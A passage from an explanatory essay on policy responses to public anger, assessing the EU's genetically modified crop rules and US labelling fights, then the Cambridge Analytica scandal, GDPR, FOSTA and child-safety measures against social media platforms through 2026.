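American officials suspected that Europe's safety concerns were an excuse to keep out cheaper crops. The economists Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson made a more careful version of this argument in the early 2000s. GM crops save the most money on large, highly mechanised farms, and in the late 1990s the average farm covered around 175 hectares in the United States but less than 20 in the EU. If farmers in both places adopted the crops, American growers would gain more and could undercut European ones, so European farmers might do better if nobody could sell GM crops in Europe.

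The trade figures could reflect a plan to protect European maize farmers, but the timing of the applications could also have produced them. American farm groups said the halt cost them about $300 million a year in maize exports, and Europeans grow a lot of maize. The EU kept importing GM soya, which its livestock farmers needed and which it could hardly grow. However, it had approved Monsanto's soya before the halt began, whereas American maize shipments increasingly contained newer varieties that were still waiting for approval.

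France is harder to fit into the protectionist account. It was the EU's largest maize producer, yet in 1996 it was the only country to support Bt176. Three years later, after the public debate had changed much more than French farms had, it helped lead the blockade.

Farm structure helps explain why few European farmers fought for the crops. In parts of Spain, a caterpillar called the corn borer regularly damages maize, and farmers there have planted Bt maize since 1998. Most farmers further north had much less to gain. Economic interests therefore probably made the halt easier to start and maintain, but they don't explain its timing well.

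### How the European rules work

The EU replaced its approval law in 2001 and added two regulations in 2003, which still govern most GM crops. A company that wants to sell a GM food applies to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU created after the BSE crisis. EFSA compares the plant with its ordinary counterpart and looks for new toxins, allergens and environmental effects. It is supposed to give an opinion within six months, but it pauses the deadline whenever it asks for more data, and applications often take years.

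The Commission then drafts a decision, and national governments vote on it. If neither side wins a large enough majority, even on a second vote, the Commission decides. Governments have deadlocked so regularly that this emergency procedure has become routine. An approval lasts ten years, after which the company must apply again.

Once a GM product is on the market, every business that handles it must tell the next business in writing that it is GM and keep records for five years. Labels are compulsory when GM material makes up more than 0.9% of an ingredient. Below that level, a company needs no label if the contamination was accidental or technically unavoidable. These rules cover even highly refined soya oil, in which a laboratory may find no modified DNA, so inspectors must rely on the paperwork.

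Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label, although feed is by far the largest use of GM crops in Europe. Labeling rules for supermarket food mainly led manufacturers to remove GM ingredients from their recipes. The economists Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère pointed out in 2003 that this leaves shoppers with little choice, because hardly any GM products remain on sale.

The system does moderately well at providing a capable and independent regulator. EFSA has the expertise and, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, doesn't have to promote the industry. But governments often abstain or vote against crops that EFSA considers safe, and leave the European Commission to take the blame. In 2015 the EU let countries ban cultivation for reasons unrelated to safety, such as land use or farm policy, and 17 did so for all or most of their territory. According to Charlie, Europe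 grows GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt on GM crop approvals at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had delayed approvals without justification and that bans in six member countries were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU's approval system was lawful, so the EU could keep its strict law. The ruling changed little because the EU had already resumed approvals.

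### Did the rules prevent any harm?

In 2016 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published the most thorough review of GM crops. Their committee examined more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. It also compared decades of health records from North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with records from Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no differences in rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease or autism that pointed to GM food as a cause. Comparisons between countries are too crude to rule out a small effect, but they would probably have revealed a large one. A 2010 review of 130 EU-funded research projects also found that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones.

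European rules therefore can't have prevented much illness by keeping those crops out of people's food. Strict testing may still have discouraged companies from developing more harmful crops. In the mid-1990s an American seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soya, and tests showed that people with nut allergies reacted to it. The company dropped the product before selling it. The safety testing was useful, but the company didn't need Europe's rules to do it.

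The case for precaution was stronger in 1999 than it is now. Pollen and seeds spread, so a mistake might be impossible to reverse, and nobody yet had years of experience with the crops. European shoppers lost little by waiting because the crops offered them few benefits. Under those conditions, a pause to collect evidence can be sensible even if the chance of serious harm is small.

Some later evidence also supported the critics. Researchers found that Bt176 pollen contained far more insecticide than pollen from other Bt maize and could harm monarch butterfly caterpillars. The governments that had opposed Bt176 were right to hesitate, although they had worried more about its antibiotic-resistance gene. In 2000, campaigners found that taco shells contained traces of StarLink, a maize that American regulators had approved only for animals. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government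 tests didn't confirm that the maize had caused any allergic reactions, but the affair showed how hard it was to remove a GM crop from a food supply that nobody was tracking.

The focus groups had also asked good questions, such as whether herbicide-resistant soya would encourage more spraying and how long pests would take to develop resistance. Marris and colleagues note that early official assessments had excluded several such questions. Sixteen years later, the National Academies called resistant weeds a major problem for farmers.

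In 2003, large British field trials found fewer weeds, fewer weed seeds and fewer of some insects in plots of GM beet and oilseed rape than in the conventional plots beside them, but more in plots of GM maize. The differences came from the weedkillers farmers used and had little to do with the inserted genes. European farmers can buy herbicide-tolerant sunflowers and oilseed rape that breeders developed by using chemicals to cause random mutations. These crops can affect wildlife in the same way, but their breeding method exempts them from the GM rules.

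The rules are therefore poorly matched to the hazard. They do more for people who object to GM farming on other grounds or want to know what they are eating. GMWatch's *CropGen report highlights absence of evidence on food safety* (2001) quotes an EU survey in which nearly 95% of people wanted the right to choose. GMWatch campaigns against GM food, but the figure comes from the European Commission's pollsters. Respecting that wish is a real benefit, though it doesn't make anyone safer.

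### What caution cost

Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and two co-authors estimated in 2007 that regulatory approval for a new insect-resistant maize cost a company between $7 million and $15 million across ten major markets. That is affordable for a widely grown crop. If approval costs $12 million and the company spreads it over ten years, it adds 12 cents a hectare for a crop planted on 10 million hectares a year, but $120 a hectare for a minor vegetable planted on 10,000. Companies have therefore put most of their money into maize, soya, cotton and rape.

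High fixed costs also favour big companies over universities and small breeders. Two firms, Bayer (which bought Monsanto in 2018) and Corteva, supplied the seed for about 72% of America's maize and 66% of its soya between 2018 and 2020. European rules are at most a partial cause of this concentration, since the industry became just as concentrated in the United States under lighter regulation. Patents, research costs and mergers all contributed. Still, expensive approvals help protect companies like Monsanto from new competitors, an odd result for campaigners who disliked its power.

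The largest losses may have been outside Europe. In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. Gains were larger in developing countries. Farmers who choose GM seed may be more skilled to begin with, which would exaggerate these averages. A trial in Bangladesh avoided that problem by randomly assigning farmers either Bt aubergines or an ordinary variety, and the Bt group's yields were about 50% higher.

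Europe's share of responsibility for the lost benefit is much less certain. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that African governments copied European rules, partly under the influence of European donors and campaigners. During a severe food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize because it might be GM. Its officials cited health fears and the risk of losing sales to Europe if farmers planted the grain. But poorer countries also have their own politics. India stopped its own Bt aubergine in 2010 after domestic protests, even though it had allowed GM cotton for years. Companies had also developed few GM varieties of African staples such as cassava.

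Europe's rules placed little burden on most Europeans but may have placed a heavy one on people who had no vote there. That burden includes harm from substitutes, because a farmer who can't plant Bt seed may spray more insecticide.

### The American fight over labels

American campaigners had more success demanding labels than trying to stop the crops. In 2012 they put Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food, to a vote in California. A September poll showed supporters ahead by more than two to one. Food and seed companies then spent about $46 million opposing the measure, five times as much as its supporters raised, and warned that it would raise grocery bills. The measure lost with 48.6% of the vote.

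Voters in Washington State considered a similar measure the next year. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, the food industry's main lobby, gave $11 million to the campaign against it under its own name. The money came from member companies, including PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and Nestlé, which had paid into a special account so that the public wouldn't see their names. The state's attorney general sued less than three weeks before the vote, and the association then revealed the donors. The measure still lost, with about 49% of the vote.

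A judge later fined the association $18 million for deliberately breaking the disclosure law, and the state's supreme court upheld the penalty in 2022, nine years after the vote. The industry won in both states, after openly outspending its opponents in California and also disguising its campaigning in Washington. The measure did only slightly better in Washington than in California, so voters showed no obvious sign of punishing the secrecy, though many had probably already voted by post or never heard about the lawsuit.

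The industry lost in Vermont, a much smaller state with fewer than 650,000 people. The state's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014 without a referendum, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. Making separate packages for Vermont was so awkward that companies such as General Mills began labelling their products nationwide. Later in July 2016, President Obama signed a federal law that preempted Vermont's. The new law required a national label but let companies use a scannable code instead of words. Campaigners who had wanted plain text thought the code let companies satisfy the law while telling most shoppers nothing.

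### Did Vermont's labels calm people down?

Many companies and scientists had opposed labels because they thought shoppers would read them as warnings. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) tested this with 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States, collected in three rounds before the labels appeared and two afterwards.

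The surveys asked different questions. A telephone survey in Vermont asked whether people supported or opposed GM ingredients in food, while a national online survey asked how worried people were that GM food was a health hazard. Both used a five-point scale on which higher numbers meant more opposition or concern. The researchers looked at how the gap between the two levels changed rather than comparing them directly, using a method economists call difference-in-differences.

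Before the labels, average opposition was 3.85 in Vermont and 3.23 elsewhere, a gap of about 0.62. Afterwards it was 3.62 in Vermont and 3.27 elsewhere, a gap of about 0.34. Opposition in Vermont therefore fell by about 0.28 points relative to the rest of the country. Attributing that fall to the labels requires assuming that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

The study's headline figure, a 19% reduction, comes from a different version of the calculation that allows each place its own trend over time. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so this version's estimate of their effect, 0.59 points, in effect includes stopping that rise as well as the fall. The simpler estimate of 0.28 points corresponds to a reduction of about 7%. Percentages also mean little on this kind of scale, because numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would change the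 7% to 10%.

A bigger problem is that the result depends heavily on one survey. Average opposition in Vermont was 3.74 in March 2014, rose to 4.01 in March 2016 and fell back to 3.72 in March 2017. The national average was 3.19 at both the start and the end, so almost nothing changed over the full three years. Labels may have reassured people who had grown more worried, or opposition may have peaked during the political fight over the law and then subsided on its own. Vermont is also a single state, so anything else that happened there in 2016 could have affected the result.

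The data are much stronger evidence that labels didn't frighten people than that labels reduced opposition by a fifth. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels might give shoppers a sense of control. Lusk also told Wallheimer, who wrote about the study for Purdue University, that people who saw the label on a brand they trusted may have decided the ingredients must be fine. The industry had spent tens of millions of dollars to prevent labeling that seems to have done it little harm.

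### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Labels on genetically modified food are about to become more common in the United States. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote the national labelling standard in 2018, and it became fully mandatory in 2022, according to FDLI's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*. The standard exempted highly refined foods, such as many sugars and oils, if tests could no longer detect modified genetic material. A group of retailers and consumer organisations challenged the standard in court in 2020, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Provisions of USDA's Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule*.

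In October 2025 an appeals court agreed with them that failing to detect the material doesn't prove that a food contains none. The court also rejected the USDA's rules on electronic disclosure but let the department keep the word "bioengineered", which many shoppers don't recognise. In August 2026 a district court gave the USDA until 1 January 2028 to rewrite the standard. Inklebarger (2026), in *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028*, expects most supermarket food to carry a label as a result, though the share will depend on what the USDA writes. If the share is that high, the United States will have far more GM labels on its shelves than Europe does.

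Europe is loosening its rules for gene-edited plants. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from an unrelated species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that such plants fell under the GM law. A new regulation replacing that position entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The old rules cover the plants until then.

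The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the regulation's two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from most of the GM rules. Seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties, but food from them needs no label. Plants with more extensive changes fall into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labels, and countries can still refuse to allow their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

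Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. This exclusion fits the hazard better than the old law did, since the British field trials had traced the damage to weedkillers. The limit on the number of changes is harder to defend as a measure of risk, because one change can have a greater effect than twenty. France's food safety agency made a similar objection, although EFSA considered the criteria scientifically justified.

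The seed industry's association, Euroseeds (2026), says the old rules had stalled European investment in plant breeding, and some evidence supports this. In 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States, complaining that much of Europe did not accept the technology. ARGE Gentechnik-frei objects in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) that, without tracing and labels, companies in Austria's GM-free food sector will struggle to keep category 1 plants out of their products. A seed-saving group points out in GMWatch's *European Parliament opens the floodgates to a wave of patents* (2026) that Parliament had demanded labels on the final products in 2024, but Parliament approved a law without them.

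Courts may still undo part of this. Slovakia and a group that includes German organic plant breeders have filed separate lawsuits against the regulation, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. In Britain, the High Court ruled in June 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully when it dropped compulsory labelling and tracing for gene-edited plants, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*.

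Europe's original GM rules have outlasted the anger of 1999 by a quarter of a century, and they still apply to the kinds of crops that provoked it. They have survived partly because the voting system makes it as hard to agree on repealing a rule as on approving a crop. The gene-editing reform took eight years from the court ruling to adoption. It removes the consumer label that people in all five countries asked for in 1998 and 1999, so unlabelled food from a new kind of engineered plant could reach European shops from 2028. Campaigners have already begun lawsuits.

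## What did the anger at Facebook and other platforms produce?

The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 led to a $5 billion federal penalty against Facebook and helped California pass a privacy law. The EU had adopted its own privacy law two years earlier, so the scandal did not cause it. Since 2021 much of the anger has shifted to children's use of social media. This has led to an age limit in Australia and very large payments in American court cases, but there is little evidence so far that children are better off. As with GM food, people had good reason to feel that nobody had consulted them, but less reason to believe the most alarming accounts of what followed.

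### What Cambridge Analytica did and what Facebook knew

Cambridge Analytica was the main brand of SCL, a British political consulting group that worked for U.S. Republican campaigns. It got its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose personality quiz, run as a Facebook app, was used by about 300,000 people. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends too, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. By comparing quiz takers' answers with the pages they had "liked", he could estimate the personalities of friends who had never seen the quiz.

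Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), found that in April 2014 Facebook reduced the data apps could get about users' friends, but gave existing apps about a year to adjust. In May Kogan asked to keep his wider access after this grace period. Facebook refused because the request broke its terms of service, but let his app keep running until the period ended. In June his company signed a contract to sell the data to SCL, and it eventually passed on information about roughly 30 million American voters.

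Facebook knew about the sale by December 2015, when the Guardian reported it. The company demanded that everyone involved delete the data, but SCL's signed certificate of deletion is dated April 2017. Facebook didn't tell the people affected, who found out in March 2018 when Christopher Wylie, a former SCL employee, gave his account to the Observer and The New York Times. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused Facebook of telling investors for more than two years that data might be misused, when it knew this had already happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the charge.

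The evidence that Facebook hid a problem is strong, but the company had stopped apps from harvesting users' friends' data in this way by 2015, three years before the public heard about it. No law passed after the scandal could have prevented this leak.

### Did the firm manipulate voters?

The scandal became famous because of the bigger claim that Cambridge Analytica had used psychological profiles to manipulate voters and had helped Donald Trump win the presidency and Britain leave the EU. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, recalled in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO's investigation* (2020) that the use of people's data became a "dinner table topic" and the subject of a television drama and a Netflix documentary.

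Her investigators went through 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and found fairly ordinary methods. The firm bought commercial data on American voters, added Kogan's, and used free, widely available software to predict traits such as which party a person favoured. The models had some success with the people whose data had been used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The firm claimed in its marketing to have over 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. Some of the firm's staff doubted that the methods worked and worried about their bosses' public statements.

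The regulator concluded that the data Kogan sold couldn't have been used in the Brexit referendum because it covered American voters. The firm did do a little work on the UK Independence Party's membership records. The regulator suspected that campaigns in the United States had used some of Kogan's data in 2016, but could not establish which data went into which campaign.

These findings are not a complete acquittal, because several senior people refused interviews and investigators found some devices damaged or encrypted. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that the press had treated a letter of limited scope as an exoneration of the Brexit campaigns, and that well-informed critics had never alleged the link the letter ruled out. That may be true of those critics, but many other people believed the link existed.

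Other research also suggests that large effects are unlikely. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning and estimated that advertising and contact had, on average, about zero effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Good targeting might beat the average, but to have a large effect, Cambridge Analytica would have needed to beat it by a lot, using models its own employees distrusted.

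Of the cases here, this is the clearest example of people believing in manipulation more strongly than the evidence justified. They were right that Facebook had let an outsider take their data and had then kept quiet, but they had little basis for thinking that the outsider had changed their votes. Most of the laws that followed dealt with the data, and they were better for it.

### Which laws came from the scandal?

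The anger contributed most to the Federal Trade Commission's penalty against Facebook. The commission, which polices unfair business practices in the United States, opened an investigation within days of Wylie's revelations. Congress had not given it general power to fine companies for a first privacy offence, but Facebook had signed an order in 2012 promising not to mislead users about their data, and the commission concluded that it had broken that promise. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, create a privacy committee on its board and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify its compliance every quarter.

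The $5 billion penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The two Democratic commissioners voted against the deal because it let the company keep collecting and using data much as before. Facebook's share price rose when news of the amount leaked. Britain fined the company £500,000, the maximum under the law in force when the data was taken. The new European law would have allowed a fine of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, or about $1.6 billion based on Facebook's 2017 figures.

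California's 2018 privacy law depended less on the scandal, because the campaign behind it had already begun. In 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, filed a ballot measure that would let Californians see what data companies held about them and stop the sale of that data. He spent about $3 million of his own money on the measure. Facebook, Google and several telecommunications companies each put $200,000 into a committee to defeat it. Facebook withdrew its support from the committee in April 2018, as Zuckerberg was testifying to Congress. Mactaggart submitted more than 600,000 signatures, far more than he needed.

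Mactaggart then offered to withdraw the measure if legislators passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day he could do so. They passed one that day with no votes against. Companies disliked the bill but feared the ballot measure more, because California's legislature can't easily amend a law that voters have approved. The bill passed mainly because of the threat of a vote, which the scandal made credible. Culpepper told Grossmann that Mactaggart kept fighting interest groups in the legislature even after the law passed. In 2020 he went back to the voters with a second measure, which created a dedicated privacy agency and allowed legislators to amend the law only in ways consistent with its purpose of protecting privacy. It won with 56% of the vote.

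The Cambridge Analytica scandal's effect on the EU's two big platform laws of 2022 is harder to judge. It probably made them easier to win support for, but Europe had enough other reasons to write them. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content. The Digital Markets Act restricts how dominant companies may favour their own services or combine people's data. Culpepper credits Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, with using the scandal to push both through. But she had already fined Google billions of euros in competition cases unrelated to Facebook's data, and Germany had passed its own law on illegal posts in 2017. The Commission proposed the two acts only in December 2020.

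Events before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, including Edward Snowden's disclosures, led Europe to adopt the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People easily mistake the law for a response to the scandal because it took effect on 25 May 2018, ten weeks after the story broke.

### Did Europe's privacy law work?

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis, such as a person's consent, for using personal data, and gives people rights to see and delete it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites and found that the average number of outside companies tracking visitors on each site fell by about 15% in the week after the law took effect. By the end of 2018 it was back to where it had started. This suggests that the law's lasting effect was smaller than the first week implied, though the number might have grown without the law.

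Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used data from a company that worked with online travel sites and found that the number of consumers it could observe fell by about 12.5%. The remaining consumers became easier to track. Many who opted out had probably been deleting their cookies before, which made each of them look like several different visitors, so the company's records became cleaner when they left. The law therefore did more for the privacy of people who opted out than for those who accepted tracking.

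The GDPR also helped the biggest companies, which people angry at those companies' power had no reason to want. Johnson and his co-authors measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If four trackers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If websites drop the smallest and give its business to the largest, the shares become 50%, 30% and 20%, and the index rises to 3,800. In the first week of the GDPR the actual index rose by 17%, largely because websites that cut back on trackers tended to keep Google.

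Small developers fared worse. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and two co-authors examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of the apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new ones fell by half. Most of the apps that vanished had few users, so losing them did little harm. The missing new apps may matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular. But the law applied to everyone at once, so the study had no unaffected apps for comparison, and other changes in 2018 could explain part of the fall.

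Enforcement has been slow. A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta (Facebook's parent company), Google and TikTok, that country is Ireland. In 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but only after other countries' regulators had overruled its decision to impose no fine. EU lawmakers seem to have learned from the slow enforcement, because the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act both let the European Commission police the largest companies itself.

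Apple may have reduced tracking more than any of these regulators. In 2021 it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. Meta expected the change to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion, twice the federal penalty. Apple had commercial reasons for the change, but the comparison suggests that a simple question that lets people refuse can limit tracking more than a long consent form.

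On the five tests, the GDPR brought a modest gain in privacy at a noticeable cost to smaller firms. It fits the hazard reasonably well, since it covers the use of data without consent that the scandal exposed. Its weakest point has been the regulator. It has lasted, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of it, including the definition of personal data, to reduce the burden on European businesses.

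### Why did Congress pass so little?

Zuckerberg answered questions from members of Congress for about ten hours over two days in April 2018. His testimony was at least as embarrassing as Goldman Sachs's at Levin's 2010 hearing. But the 2010 hearing helped a bill that was already on the Senate floor, and in 2018 there was no comparable privacy bill that public anger could help.

When serious bills did appear, their supporters disagreed over whether a federal law should override state laws. Companies now wanted a federal law, but only if it replaced California's. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but California's officials objected that it would weaken their residents' rights, and Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, did not bring it to a floor vote. The law California had already passed thus made a national one harder to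 pass. Legislators also disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue, which business groups strongly opposed.

Disagreement among voters explains less. In the survey experiment that used the Cambridge Analytica story, people on the left and right reacted about equally, but their representatives wanted different remedies. Many Republicans thought platforms removed too much conservative speech, while many Democrats thought they left up too many falsehoods. The Senate's filibuster is also only a partial explanation. In July 2024 the Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not pass it, partly because of fears that it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

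Europe had fewer of these obstacles. The Commission had officials whose job was to draft laws, and most of the largest platforms were foreign, so Europe had less domestic industry to protect. In California, a ballot measure gave one rich man a way around the lobbyists. The public can't usually count on ballot measures, since few people can afford to spend $3 million on one.

### A law that may have added harm

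Congress did pass one important law against platforms in the spring of 2018, and it reflects poorly on legislating in anger. Since 1996, Section 230 had protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The new law, usually called FOSTA, removed that protection for sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking, and made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution. The Senate approved it 97 to 2 on 21 March, four days after the Cambridge Analytica story appeared, but the House had already passed it and the scandal was unrelated.

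FOSTA's main target was Backpage, a site for classified advertisements. A Senate investigation had found that Backpage edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that the person for sale was a child. The outrage was justified, but federal agents used existing laws to seize Backpage on 6 April, five days before the president signed FOSTA.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime. It also found that the market had split up and moved to sites hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence and find victims.

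Sex workers say the law put them in danger, because other sites closed the pages they had used to find clients, check their identities and warn each other about violent ones. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group, about a third of those who worked online reported more violence from clients, and nearly three-quarters said their income had become less stable. The group surveyed only about a hundred such workers and campaigned against the law, so these figures can't show how common the harm was. The economist Scott Cunningham and two co-authors studied the opposite change, Craigslist's opening of an erotic services section in different cities at different times, and estimated that it cut murders of women by at least 10%. An effect that large is hard to believe, because sex workers make up only a small share of female murder victims, but some reduction is plausible.

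FOSTA does badly on nearly all the tests. There is no good evidence that it reduced trafficking, and some evidence that it pushed people out of a relatively safe way of working and into more dangerous ones. It was also aimed at a website that the government could close without the new law.

### Frances Haugen and the turn to children

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, had copied before leaving. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that the figure applied only to girls who had already reported such problems. In Senate testimony that October, Haugen argued that Facebook repeatedly chose profit over safety.

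This was another case of hiding a risk, and it gave the campaign against platforms victims who drew more sympathy than people whose data had leaked. Within weeks, Facebook suspended its plans for a children's version of Instagram. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation that November, and more than 40 of them sued the company in October 2023.

The slides recorded what teenagers said about themselves, which is weak evidence of cause and effect. Better studies point to some harm. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges as Facebook reached them one after another between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened where it arrived. But they studied an early version of Facebook, and its users were adults. In 2023 the US National Academies reviewed the research on adolescents and found too little evidence to conclude that social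 media had changed their health across the population. It could still badly harm a minority of teenagers without a clear effect on the average.

American courts are hearing claims that social media harms young people while scientists still disagree about whether it does. Young people's lawyers avoid Section 230 by blaming the design of the apps, such as endless scrolling and videos that start by themselves, instead of what other users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles trial that October, leaving Snapchat's owner, Snap, as the only defendant. Thousands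 of similar lawsuits are pending, so each verdict affects what the companies will pay to settle the others.

In August Meta settled with nearly every state. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta will also strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Other reports put the total at up to $18 billion. Either amount is far more than Congress or the Federal Trade Commission ever obtained from Meta. The attorneys general used old consumer protection laws, so they did not need 60 votes in the Senate to pass a new one.

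New Mexico refused to join and went to trial twice. In March a jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million over child safety. In September another jury, in a trial about Cambridge Analytica, found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). Jurors counted one violation for each person in a statement's audience, which for some statements meant all of the state's roughly 2.1 million residents, and the total came to nearly 44 million. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation.

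*New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026) reports that the judge found Zuckerberg knew people misunderstood their privacy settings and exploited their confusion. Meta says it will appeal. One of its arguments, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026), is that the jury never found that any New Mexican had heard the statements or suffered from them. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the penalty but a less reasonable one to imposing any penalty, because consumer law can punish a company for deceiving people even if nobody can trace the damage. Six other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims for a combined $459.2 million. If New Mexico's penalty survives, a state with well under 1% of the country's people will collect five times what the federal government did for the whole country, and the money will go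 to the state's schools. These sums have no clear, consistent relation to the harm done.

### Australia's age limit

Australia took a simpler approach with a law, passed in November 2024, that requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The law does not penalize children or parents.

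Haugen's disclosures were only a distant cause of Australia's age limit for social media. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, began working on a limit after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. Rupert Murdoch's Australian newspapers campaigned for a limit too. They also had a commercial grievance, because Meta had recently said that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. The federal Parliament passed the bill about a week after receiving it.

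One reasonable argument for a rule that covers everyone is that a family that bans an app alone isolates its child, whereas a general ban might not. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if their fellow students stayed on it, but the students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave together. Many of them used the app mainly because others did.

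The early official figures looked impressive. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first days, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) from eSafety, the regulator responsible for the law. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of those accounts must have been duplicates or unused. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reported that the share of under-16s with accounts had dropped from 49.7% to 31.3%. In April, Howell's *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?* (2026) described progress as modest and noted that the regulator's first compliance report relied on a survey of 898 parents.

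A fuller evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed both parents and children, more than 4,000 before the law took effect and about 1,000 of them again three months afterwards. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, so about four in five children who would have had an account still did. Half of the children who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and another 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly.

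Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. They used messaging services and online games more often than before. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask only parents. This rise may also be an unintended harm if children who expect disapproval stop telling their parents about trouble online. But the share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. If Bursztyn and his colleagues are right about why students stay, that change could eventually matter more than the accounts.

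Independent researchers found even less effect. A University of Newcastle study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). That is higher than the regulator's figure for accounts because many children watch without an account or borrow somebody else's. Neither study had a comparison group in a country without the law, and three months is a short time. Both are good evidence that platforms had not enforced the limit, but they don't help much in predicting what an enforced limit would do.

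Banning accounts for children under 16 is a questionable fix in any case. Children can still watch videos on some of these services without an account, and when they turn 16 they get the same endless scrolling the law had kept from them. Rules on design would address that more directly and would also protect adults.

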